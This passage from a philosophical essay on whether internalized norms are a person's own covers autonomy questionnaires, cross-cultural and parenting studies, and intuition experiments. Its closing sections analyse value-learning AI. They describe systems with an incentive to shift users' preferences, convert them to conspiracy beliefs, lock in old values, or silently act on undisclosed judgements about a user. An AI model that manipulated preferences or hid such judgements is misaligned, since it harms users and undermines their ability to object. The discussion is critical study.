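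Chirkov (2008), in *Culture, Personal Autonomy and Individualism*, includes a questionnaire that measures these motives. People rate six possible reasons for a behaviour, such as helping a relative who is short of money, from 1 ("not at all because of this reason") to 5 ("completely because of this reason"). Four of the reasons match the types above. The fifth is that the behaviour is fun, and the sixth is that the person has no good reason, which would fit the neighbour who fasts only because it is that day of the year.

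Researchers combine the four main ratings into a relative autonomy index. With the usual weights, the formula is

relative autonomy = (2 × integrated) + identified − introjected − (2 × external).

Scores therefore range from −12 to +12. Suppose Naomi rates the external reason (outside pressure) 1, the introjected reason (guilt) 2, the identified reason 5 and the integrated reason 4. Her score is 8 + 5 − 2 − 2 = 9. Daniel rates the introjected reason 5 and the others 1, so his score is 2 + 1 − 5 − 2 = −4. Ruth rates the external reason 5, the introjected reason 2 and the others 1, so her score is 2 + 1 − 2 − 10 = −9.

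The index puts these three in a sensible order, but it loses information by subtracting. Someone who rates every reason 5 scores zero, and so does someone who rates every reason 1. The first may be strongly committed to her family's customs and also terrified of breaking them, while the second may hardly care about them.

The integrated item raises a different problem because it asks whether the person has thought about the behaviour, considered the alternatives and freely chosen it. The observant believer's faith may fit with everything else she values even if she has never considered giving it up. If she answers honestly, she will score lower than a convert whose new religion still fits poorly with the rest of his life.

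### Cultural practices in six countries

Some cultural psychologists doubt that autonomy matters equally everywhere. Joan Miller, whom Chirkov quotes, suggested that in some societies people may be satisfied and well adapted under authoritarian control. If so, worrying about whether people's norms are their own might be a Western prejudice.

Chirkov, Kaplan and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* with 559 people (111 in South Korea, 159 in Russia, 94 in Turkey and 195 in the United States). A follow-up added 127 students in Brazil and 142 in Canada. Participants rated their reasons for four kinds of cultural practice. Individualist practices put a person's own goals first, and collectivist ones put the group's goals first. Either can be horizontal, treating people as equals, or vertical, involving rank or competition. Relying on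 oneself is horizontal individualism, and trying to do a job better than others is vertical individualism. Sharing small things with neighbours is horizontal collectivism. Vertical collectivism includes giving up a hobby because one's family disapproves. It also includes looking after one's family at the expense of what one wants, the norm Elena grew up with.

Chirkov gives the average relative autonomy scores for all six countries.

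| Country | Horizontal individualism | Horizontal collectivism | Vertical individualism | Vertical collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6.11 | 6.05 | 3.56 | 5.12 |
| Canada | 3.86 | 4.08 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| South Korea | 5.48 | 4.47 | 1.78 | 1.17 |
| Russia | 5.18 | 4.13 | 2.80 | 2.87 |
| Turkey | 5.41 | 5.44 | 3.81 | 2.30 |
| United States | 4.62 | 3.65 | 0.69 | −0.71 |

Controlled motives outweighed autonomous ones only among the American students, and only for deferring to family and group. In every country, people had more autonomous reasons for horizontal practices than for vertical ones. Part of this gap may come from the wording, since one of the vertical items is about pleasing one's family by doing something one detests, which few people are likely to say they do gladly.

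The main finding was that in all six countries, people who had more autonomous reasons for their practices also reported greater well-being, whether the practices were collectivist or individualist. A Korean student who puts his family first because he believes in doing so is therefore likely to be doing better than one who does it out of guilt. The same goes for Americans who rely on themselves out of belief rather than guilt. This counts against Miller's suggestion and against the assumption that a duty to one's family must feel imposed.

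"Well-being" doesn't simply mean happiness here. The World Database of Happiness, a research archive, excludes the 2003 study because it lacked a measure of happiness that met the archive's standards for validity. The samples also came largely from universities, and students may have had more practice than most people at giving reasons for what they do.

Bryja (2012) compared students in Ecuador and Britain and distinguished two forms of autonomy: acting on goals one came up with oneself, and sincerely endorsing what came from outside. The first was associated with well-being in both countries, but the second only in Ecuador. Endorsing an absorbed norm is the second form, so a finding that autonomy is good for people may not extend to a British student who has come to endorse her parents' religion.

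People's reasons for following a practice can also affect how it feels to follow it. *Motives Behind the Veil* (Legate, Weinstein and colleagues, 2020) links women's feelings when wearing a veil to their reasons for wearing one. As in Bicchieri's example, an observer who sees only the veil would miss both.

### Reasons for following a whole way of life

People may absorb a way of life without thinking of it as a set of separate practices. In *The Cultural Internalization Scale*, Lynch (2020) therefore asked people about their culture as a whole. American students first answered questions about how American they felt. They then rated eleven reasons for living in an American way, to the extent that they did. Four were internal, such as personal importance or enjoyment, and seven were external, such as success or other people's acceptance.

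Among the 149 students in the first study, those with stronger internal reasons for following their culture tended to have higher self-esteem (a correlation of 0.17) and greater satisfaction with life (0.21). Those with stronger external reasons tended to have more symptoms of depression (0.24). Correlations run from −1 to 1, and one of 0.21 means differences in internal reasons account for about 4% of the differences in life satisfaction. The link is weak, so a student's satisfaction with life is a poor guide to why she follows her culture.

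The second study compared 205 American students with 245 in China, and the Chinese results fit the theory poorly. Among the Chinese students, internal reasons had no clear link to general well-being, but both internal and external reasons went with feeling lively and satisfied in close relationships. Lynch had not expected this result for external reasons. One possible explanation is that wanting other people's acceptance is not the same kind of pressure everywhere. Another is that the scale measured external reasons badly in China, where its items correlated poorly with one another and Lynch had to drop one to improve the match.

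In all three groups, people with stronger internal reasons also tended to have stronger external ones, so most people are evidently not pure cases like Ruth or Naomi. Someone may keep her culture's customs both because she loves them and because her colleagues would think less of her if she didn't, and the second reason does not cancel the first.

### Parents who make affection conditional

Parents who use conditional regard show more affection when a child behaves as they wish and less when she doesn't. For example, a father might stop speaking to his daughter whenever she disagrees with him. Some psychologists have recommended the method because it seems to get children to behave well even when nobody is watching. Assor and colleagues suspected that it works by producing introjection: a child who has to earn her parents' esteem may come to feel that she must also behave well to think well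 of herself.

Researchers asked 110 university students, 60 women and 50 men, how far their parents' affection had depended on their hiding fear and anger, helping others, doing well at school and practising sport. The students also reported how compelled they now felt to do each of these things, how much they felt they chose to do it, and how often they did it. The more a parent's affection had depended on a behaviour, the more inner compulsion the student reported to do it. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.53, and the strongest was between mothers' conditional affection for helpfulness and the student's compulsion to be helpful.

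Conditional affection also correlated with more of the behaviour the parents had wanted, though these correlations were mostly weaker. Students whose parents' affection had depended on hiding fear and anger hid them more often (correlations of 0.20 for mothers and 0.32 for fathers). Students whose mothers had made affection depend on helpfulness or sport also tended to do more of these things, but the correlations for studying were close to zero. Assor and colleagues found that inner compulsion accounted for the link with behaviour, as they had suspected. Students whose parents had used conditional affection also tended to resent their parents and to have self-esteem that rose and fell sharply. In several areas, they said that their satisfaction after a success soon faded.

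Students whose mothers had made affection depend on helpfulness felt more compelled to help, but their sense of choosing to help was no weaker (the correlation with felt choice was zero). A person can apparently feel driven to be kind and still feel that she chooses to be, so a son like Daniel might have Naomi's conviction as well as his guilt.

The kind of help may differ too. *The Emotional and Academic Consequences of Parental Conditional Regard* (Roth, Assor and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier study by Roth in which young adults who remembered conditional affection tended to have introjected the norm of helping others, and to help to feel better about themselves. Two people brought up to be helpful may therefore have absorbed different values, with one caring about the person who needs help and the other about being a helpful person.

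Parents also seem to pass the method on. Assor and colleagues studied 124 mothers and their daughters at university. Mothers who remembered that their own parents' affection had depended on school results had lower self-esteem. Their daughters were also more likely to say that the mothers treated them the same way (correlations of 0.21 for grandmothers' conditional affection and 0.36 for grandfathers'). The mothers had taken in a way of raising children that had apparently harmed them.

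This evidence rests on adults' memories of childhood, and someone who feels driven and unhappy may remember her parents as colder than they were. Roth and colleagues reduced this problem in two studies of Israeli ninth-graders (169 and 156 students) by collecting data from other people as well as the child.

*Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) combined 238 studies of parenting in general, with more than 126,000 participants in 38 countries. Parents support autonomy when they consider their child's point of view, explain their rules and let the child make decisions suited to their age. They are psychologically controlling when they use guilt, threats, harsh punishment or the withdrawal of love. Firm rules don't count as psychological control if the parents are fair about them, so Sam's parents can be strict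 about lying and still support his autonomy.

Parents' autonomy support correlated with children's well-being (0.30), and psychological control correlated with ill-being, meaning depression, anxiety and negative moods (0.26). Each correlation remained after accounting for the other kind of parenting (0.26 and 0.20). Parents who only stop using guilt therefore can't expect all the benefits of explaining and listening. Neither correlation depended on how individualist or hierarchical a country was.

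But this evidence has gaps. Nearly half the studies came from North America, and too few came from Africa, South America or Oceania to analyse separately. About three-quarters measured everything at one time, so they can't show whether controlling parents make children unhappy or unhappy children make their parents more controlling. The link between psychological control and ill-being appeared when children, mothers or fathers described the parenting, but it was not statistically significant when outsiders such as teachers or trained observers did. Outsiders may miss what happens at home. The link may also be partly between a child's mood and her opinion of her parents.

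Even so, the findings give philosophers who ignore a value's history a practical reason to care about upbringing. Frankfurt could accept that guilt and love withdrawal tend to produce adults who don't endorse their norms, while explanation tends to produce adults who do, and still hold that only the adult's endorsement makes a norm her own. The evidence doesn't refute him, because it is about which methods lead to which attitudes, and he and Christman disagree about whether the method matters when the attitude is the same.

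### What a high score leaves open

The four types of regulation closely match the difference between Daniel and Naomi, but a high score does not prove that a norm is a person's own, partly because all the scores are self-reports. The fashion student might say that she looks after her appearance because it matters to her. She might also say that she has considered the alternatives, if she once spent a weekend without make-up and hated it. People often mistake the causes of their own behaviour, and someone who has learned that good daughters help gladly has a reason to describe her guilt as conviction, even to herself.

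The problem would remain even if respondents were perfectly honest. Leah's elders could teach her that their doctrine is the most important thing in her life and that she has freely accepted it. If she believes them, she will rate the identified and integrated reasons 5. JoJo would probably get the maximum score of 12 for cruelty. Nobody forces him to be cruel, he feels no guilt when he shows mercy, he thinks cruelty is important for a ruler, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be like this, he answers yes.

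Someone who accepts Frankfurt's theory will think these scores are correct, while critics will think they show what is wrong with the questionnaire. The two sides disagree about whether endorsement is enough to make a norm a person's own, and the index can't settle this because it measures something very close to endorsement. It is better at identifying norms that are not a person's own. If a man says he sees no point in a custom and keeps it only because he would feel ashamed to stop, he doesn't value it according to nearly every theory.

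Across thousands of people, willing commitment tends to go with doing well, which is a good reason for parents to explain their rules. But well-being doesn't show whether a value is a person's own, because a person can own a value that makes her miserable. Suppose Elena turns down the job because she is convinced that she should be with her father, and then spends three lonely years nursing him. Her unhappiness wouldn't show that the conviction belonged to her aunts. Similarly, the Deferential Wife's contentment doesn't show that her deference is her own, although it may be.

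### How observers decide what belongs to someone's true self

When people doubt a self-report, they rely on their own judgement of the case. Philosophers of autonomy often do this when they describe someone like the Deferential Wife and ask whether she seems to govern herself. Experiments suggest that the judge's own values strongly influence such judgements.

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014) that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. People with different values therefore disagreed about which behaviour revealed the same person's true self.

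Another of their experiments set a man's beliefs against his feelings. Respondents tended to place his true self on whichever side they approved of. If a man believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men, a liberal is more likely than a conservative to say that the attraction is part of his true self. Respondents therefore did not consistently favour what the man judges to be good, as Watson's theory does, or his feelings, as a romantic might.

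This matters for Friedman's housewife, who believes that her place is in the home and is miserable there. Many readers feel that her frustration expresses what she really wants, and this seemed to count against Frankfurt's early theory. But most readers of academic philosophy also think she would be right to want more than housework, and that may be why they see her frustration this way. The same doubt applies to Huck Finn. Readers who admire his loyalty to Jim will readily say that it is more truly his than the rules he learned, whatever theory of ownership is correct.

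Defenders of substantive theories could cite the experiments as support. If ordinary people think of the true self as good, then perhaps the concept of a person's own values includes a moral standard, and Wolf and Stoljar were right to look for one. But on this reading, liberals and conservatives would have to settle their moral disagreement before they could agree on whether a man's attraction was his own. It is also doubtful that "true self" means the same as "own value", since someone might believe that every torturer has some good deep down and still think that the torturer's cruelty is his own.

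### JoJo and a woman who endures abuse

Wolf expected people to doubt that JoJo is responsible for his cruelty, given how his father raised him. Faraci and Shoemaker asked laypeople and found little support for her expectation. This weakens her case against Frankfurt and Watson, because she meant JoJo to be a clear counterexample to their theories.

But the experiment is weaker evidence about whether JoJo's values are his own. Respondents may have blamed him because, like Faraci and Shoemaker's students, they found it hard to believe that he couldn't have known better. If people generally suppose that everyone is good deep down, that would help explain their disbelief. Unlike Wolf, they may be imagining a JoJo who hears his prisoners scream, feels a faint objection and ignores it.

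In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty and colleagues surveyed people without philosophical training about a woman who endures domestic violence. Theorists disagree about whether such a woman must be irrational or unfree, or may be responding sensibly to her options. Respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to her and tended to see these attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was.

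This seems to conflict with the experiments on the true self, since hardly anyone thinks it good for a woman to put up with violence. But respondents may have seen her acceptance as prudence or endurance, which they could admire while condemning the man who hit her. They may also have thought of her identity as the person she has become, not as something good hidden underneath.

The survey also found some tendency to blame the victim. That should worry anyone who thinks it is always respectful to call a woman's attitudes free and her own, because people who see her staying as a free choice may conclude that the violence is partly her fault. This is an easy mistake to make, but a man who hits his wife is at fault however freely she stays. The respondents' gender and politics affected their judgements, but the cultural setting of the story did not. Khader and others worry that Western observers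 are quicker to treat women in other cultures as dupes, but the respondents didn't do so, at least in this story.

### Reversing the case

A survey can't settle who is right about ownership, because a majority can be confused. But philosophers of autonomy have often had little evidence except how cases strike them. If a philosopher writes that a woman's deference is plainly not her own, and other people don't find this plain, he needs an argument. The claim that the Deferential Wife does not govern herself needs one for the same reason. Garnett's account of how the wife treats her husband's wishes provides an argument that doesn't depend on disliking her marriage.

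One way to check an intuition about a case is to reverse the values and keep the structure. In a reversed version of Friedman's housewife case, a woman believes that she ought to have a career but is miserable at the office. She longs to be at home with her children and regards the longing as a weakness to overcome. If frustration can reveal what the housewife really wants, this woman's frustration should count just as much. Readers who want to say that she has merely absorbed a sexist ideal are judging by the content of her wish, since her feelings conflict with her principles in the same way as the housewife's.

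Huck's case can also be reversed. Suppose a boy grows up among abolitionists and sincerely believes slavery is wicked, but when a runaway asks for help, he can't bring himself to give it because he feels contempt for the man. If Huck's inability to betray Jim shows what Huck really cares about, the boy's inability to help may show what he really cares about. Some people will accept this and conclude that the boy's principles are shallow. Anyone who thinks Huck's feelings are his own but the boy's are not needs to identify a difference besides Huck's feelings being kinder.

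Some intuitions seem to hold even when we approve of the new values. The dean's brainwashers replaced Beth's broad interests with a devotion to work, and most readers think that the devotion isn't hers. Suppose they had instead made a selfish man generous overnight. We might be pleased with the result, but it would still be strange to say the next morning that he had come to value generosity for himself. Enoch's objection about good preferences instilled by unjust means relies on a similar judgement. Approval of the new values can't explain this hesitation, so the hesitation is better evidence that history matters than our intuitions about JoJo are.

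## How a system that learns human values should treat absorbed norms

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value. It usually has much less evidence than a psychologist, who can ask Daniel why he fasts, or a reader of Beth's story, who knows what the dean did to her. It may have only a record of what Daniel does on Yom Kippur, which looks the same as Naomi's. The difference between their reasons matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to people's values, because the system acts on its estimate. It may rank jobs for Elena, plan her week or draft the email that turns an offer down.

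### Inferring a value from behaviour

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common method for inferring a person's preferences from her choices. The learner assumes that she usually chooses what she prefers but sometimes makes mistakes. It gives each option c a probability proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility to her and β measures how consistently she picks the best one. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks the best option. The learner then looks for utilities that would make her actual choices likely.

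If a person can either conform to a norm or not, and she conforms with probability p, the rule makes her log-odds of conforming, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal to β times the difference in utility between the two options. Let her log-odds be v in private and v + s when other people can see her, so s is the effect of being observed.

Suppose Clara and Victor both conform 95% of the time in public, but in private Clara conforms 90% of the time and Victor 20%. Each has public log-odds of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. Clara's v is ln(0.9 / 0.1), about 2.2, which leaves about 0.7 for s. Victor's v is ln(0.2 / 0.8), about −1.4, so his s is about 4.3. A learner that saw them only in public and assumed their behavior reflected their values would expect both to conform 95% of the time in private. It would be nearly right about Clara, who has internalized the norm, but badly wrong about Victor, who is mostly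 complying, as Ruth is.

The inference assumes that an audience affects behavior only through pressure. A man may stand for the national anthem in a stadium but stay on his sofa when it comes on television, because he values standing together with others. His s is large even though he isn't afraid of anyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some preferences depend on other people in this way, and they think AI systems should sometimes respect such preferences as they are.

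It is also hard to observe people in private without ending their privacy. If Ruth knows that her phone logs the lunch she eats abroad, she is no longer eating unobserved. Leah may never be unobserved, since she believes that God knows her thoughts. In that case, her v already contains what would be s in someone else.

Even a perfect estimate of v would leave the main question open. Suppose v is the sum of a part due to conviction and a part due to guilt. Clara's choices show that the sum is 2.2, but it could be all conviction, like Naomi's, or all guilt, like Daniel's. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a choice to put career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Adding assumptions about how people err doesn't fully solve this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann,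 who showed that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people systematically choose what they want least.

Separating conviction from guilt would not be enough either. Suppose one woman is a contented believer whose teachers welcomed her questions, and the elders indoctrinated another. If both conform 90% of the time when alone, and both do so from conviction, the learner gets the same data from each.

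### What each theory would need to know

The theories of ownership disagree about what else the learner should find out.

| Theory | What the learner would need | How it could find out | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, Watson | Whether she endorses the norm, or thinks it good | Ask her | Low, if she may decline to answer |
| Christman, Mele | How she came to hold it, and how she would react to that history | Long interviews, old letters, relatives' memories | High, for her relatives as well |
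| Meyers, Westlund | Whether she uses her skills on this norm and takes criticism as addressed to her | Conversations that challenge her | High, since it amounts to testing her |
| Benson | Whether she feels fit to answer for what she does | Questions about her self-worth | High, since the answers show where she is easy to manipulate |
| Oshana | Whether she could safely live otherwise | Laws and wages; her savings; how her husband behaves | Low for public facts, dangerous for the rest if he can read her messages |

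Enoch would also want to know whether injustice against her had shaped the preference. Much of this information is about people who never agreed to give it, such as her parents. Some of it was never recorded, such as how her teachers reacted to her questions when she was seven. A self-report is easy to get, but a person may describe her guilt as conviction.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude to learn when they lead people to make value judgments that are inauthentic, or untrue to their own values. They used a tool that summarises behaviour without showing researchers the raw text. Even with this many conversations, they mainly measured the potential for distortion, such as a user repeatedly asking the assistant who is in the right, because they note that a transcript usually doesn't reveal a user's authentic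 values.

### Two ways to be wrong

If the learner discounts a value that is really the person's own, it overrides her. For example, the observant believer asks for help finding work near her community, but the assistant attributes her wish to social pressure and lists jobs in distant cities first. Accepting an imposed value, however, helps entrench it. When Enoch's hungry woman asks for a meal plan, the assistant gives her the family's smallest portions every week, as if that were normal.

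Suppose that serving an imposed norm does 1 unit of harm and overriding an owned value does 3 (this ratio is also invented). If p is the probability that the norm is imposed, accepting it has an expected harm of p and discounting it has an expected harm of 3(1 − p), so discounting is better only if p is above 3/4. At p = 1/2, the expected harm is 0.5 from accepting and 1.5 from discounting. Asking her a question that reliably settled the matter would then be worthwhile if the time, embarrassment and lost privacy did her less than 0.5 units of harm.

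The arithmetic is easy, but given the same facts, a follower of Frankfurt would put p near zero for the hungry woman and Enoch would put it high. More data won't settle their disagreement. The ratio is also disputable. If an assistant wrongly overrides a woman, she may notice and complain, and she can correct the error if the assistant is open about what it did. If it wrongly follows a norm she absorbed, she sees nothing to complain about, and the mistake can continue for decades. But following the norm for one more week usually leaves her no worse off than she was, while a wrong correction harms her in a new way.

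### Accepting the norm

For most requests, the simplest policy is also respectful: take the person's preferences as they are. Someone booking a pilgrimage doesn't want the travel agent to ask whether her faith is really hers. But this policy becomes ambiguous when a system acts on a person's preferences for a long time and can also change them, because "her preferences" may then mean those she has at the start, at the current moment or at the end.

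In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this problem, in which a person's way of evaluating outcomes can change from one step to the next, partly because of what the system does. In one example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

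Such a system has an incentive to produce what Elster called adaptive preferences. It can make the fox more satisfied by persuading him that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman who has learned to want little is also easier to satisfy than one who wants a fair share of the food, so the system could encourage women to want less without having any view about them.

A system that always serves the person's initial preferences has the opposite fault. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A system that had learned Martha's values when she was twenty, when obedience was her own value, would have helped her stay in the sect for the next ten years.

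### Discounting the norm

A system could instead optimise the preferences that someone has judged to be right, such as those a person would have without bias or social pressure. Carroll and colleagues call this "privileged reward", one of the eight notions of alignment they compare. It works if the designers choose the right preferences, but they can't derive that choice from the mathematics. The numbers in Bob's case would be the same if the videos were piano lessons and he hated practising until he had learned to play, but many people would then approve of the influence.

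Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about economists who try to launder preferences by removing the effects of bias, addiction or poor information. To do this, an economist has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition. The preferences don't settle that, so the economist has to rely on a view about what is good for people. Christman had the same problem in defining distorted reflection.

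Edelman and colleagues therefore want AI systems to use "thick" models of value, which record why a person values something and how it connects to her other concerns. One suggestion is to count a change as an improvement if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. This test suits Elena's case well if she replaces "daughters nurse the sick" with "the whole family takes turns" because the first rule left out her brother. The test could help a learner tell a considered change from drift under pressure. It is less useful for a norm the person has never reconsidered, because there is no change to examine.

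Wrongly discounting a norm also affects more people when an AI system does it. A mother who dismisses her daughter's modesty as social pressure affects one girl, but a company that builds this judgement into an assistant applies it to every user. Users who do hold modesty as their own value would each have to argue with a system that attributes their arguments to their upbringing.

### Staying uncertain and asking

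In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI assistant should answer three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If participants offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It then wrote a card describing the value behind those choices, leaving out anything that mattered only as a means. Participants also judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation. Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well.

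Klingefjord and colleagues argue that social pressure can't easily produce a fake value of this kind, because people know what to attend to only if they have regularly acted on the value. This is plausible for political slogans, but it doesn't rule out a norm that someone has lived by since childhood. The Deferential Wife has years of practice, so she could explain in detail how she notices that her husband is tired, which guests he would enjoy and when to drop a subject. The card would describe her deference very well, but the method doesn't determine how people came to live by their values.

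Asking people what they value can also change their answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form their preferences when asked, so the wording or order of questions alters what they report. They conclude that eliciting a preference also influences how it forms. An assistant that asks the believer every week whether she really wants to keep the fast pressures her, even if each question is neutral. Edelman and colleagues add that after a long conversation it is hard to tell a preference the user already had from a suggestion she merely accepted, and a system may treat its own suggestion as proof of what she values.

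Asking is still the best of the three policies when a lot depends on the answer, because the person can correct the question as well as answer it. But the learner should ask rarely, and she should be free to ignore the question. For most purposes, the learner can start from Quante's recommended default for people in general and treat a value as the person's own unless there is a specific reason for doubt. A very large gap between her public and private behavior might be such a reason, as might her saying that she is afraid to stop following the norm.

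The learner can also act on a value without strengthening it. If Elena says she is staying with her father, an assistant can arrange the nurse's visits without telling her that good daughters stay, and it can mention that her employer allows late starts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose something similar, arguing that a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant and not simply satisfy preferences. This makes the problem more manageable because a good human assistant can be tactful about a client's marriage without a theory of autonomy. But people who disagree about the Deferential Wife will also disagree about what a good assistant would say to her.

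### How the learner becomes part of the upbringing

A system that learns people's values can also influence them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce those beliefs in what they generate, and then absorb the reinforced beliefs in later training. The hypothesis is that this loop entrenches existing values and beliefs and makes them less diverse. If that is right, a model could mistake a norm that many people follow only to please their neighbours for something they value, and then advise them to follow it.

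Sharma and colleagues studied individual conversations. Severe cases of users handing their moral judgments over to the assistant were rare, between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves ("am I wrong?") and seldom disputed it. The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgment had demonstrably become inauthentic, but they could detect one only if the user said so in the same conversation, which someone who had really adopted the assistant's values would have no reason to do.

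In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Training assistants on such ratings could therefore encourage distortion. The ratings don't show that the users were wrong to defer, and Sharma and colleagues say, as Agnes would, that deference isn't harmful in itself.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what might happen to a whole population. Each person has values V, and her assistant has an estimate M of them. The values that fit current social conditions, E, keep shifting. In the simplest version,

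change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull on the person, w is how fast she adapts to her surroundings, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. If E moves at a steady speed, she ends up trailing it by (α + λ) / (λw) steps. With the model's default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), that is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. The assistant's estimate trails her by 1/λ, or 10 steps, however strong its pull is. An assistant that holds her back a great deal therefore fits her exactly as well as one that doesn't, so she has no reason to stop using it, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

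People also make the norms they adapt to. If norms respond to people as fast as people respond to norms, the model implies that these assistants slow social change from a half to a third of the pace that outside events alone would produce.

The model shows that a learner can unintentionally hold people to their old values just by being slightly out of date. But it counts people as well adapted when their values match those that work best in their society. A woman who keeps her belief in equality while her country turns against it is therefore maladapted, and so is an observant believer among people who are losing their faith. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change can be morally necessary, but the remedy they propose is an assistant whose pull weakens as the user's values diverge from those around her. That would have helped Martha once she was outside the sect,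 but it would give the believer the least support when the pressure on her to conform was greatest.

Other proposals limit how much a system may change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider allowing a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rule is safe but often permits nothing. Leah as a believer and Leah as an apostate, for example, would disagree about almost any help with her life. Kanwal and Tran would cap the amount and speed of change relative to a baseline, often what would have happened without the system. For Leah, that baseline is ten more years with the elders. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm.

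They also require that the person, looking back at the end, would endorse what happened. On its own, this condition would permit what the dean's brainwashers did to Beth, since she may be glad of her new values. It has to be combined with the cap, which depends on someone's judgement about which baseline is right.

Correcting a factual belief is safer. An assistant that had learned from many of Bicchieri's veiled women could tell each of them, without naming anyone, that most of the others dislike the veil too. Telling them might end the practice in a year. The assistant would influence the women enormously, but each would be deciding for herself with a better idea of what her neighbours think. Kanwal and Tran similarly distinguish errors of fact, which a system may help to reduce, from moral disagreement.

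Correcting a value is different because the system helps produce the evidence for its own judgment. Suppose an assistant classes the Deferential Wife's deference as imposed. It begins to suggest courses and jobs, asks what she would like for herself, and describes marriages between equals. Two years later she wants a career, and the assistant concludes that her real preferences have emerged. If it had praised her devotion instead, she might have become more devoted, and by the same reasoning the assistant would have concluded that the devotion was her real preference.

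Her wish for a career may still be her own, for the same reasons that Naomi's fast may be hers. But the assistant is now part of that wish's history, along with her mother and her priest, so we can ask how hard the assistant makes it for her to question what she is learning, as we did with Leah's elders. Questioning is easier if the assistant tells her that it has been treating her deference as social pressure and lets her switch that off. If it only reorders the jobs on her screen, she can't object, because she doesn't know that it has made a judgement about her.
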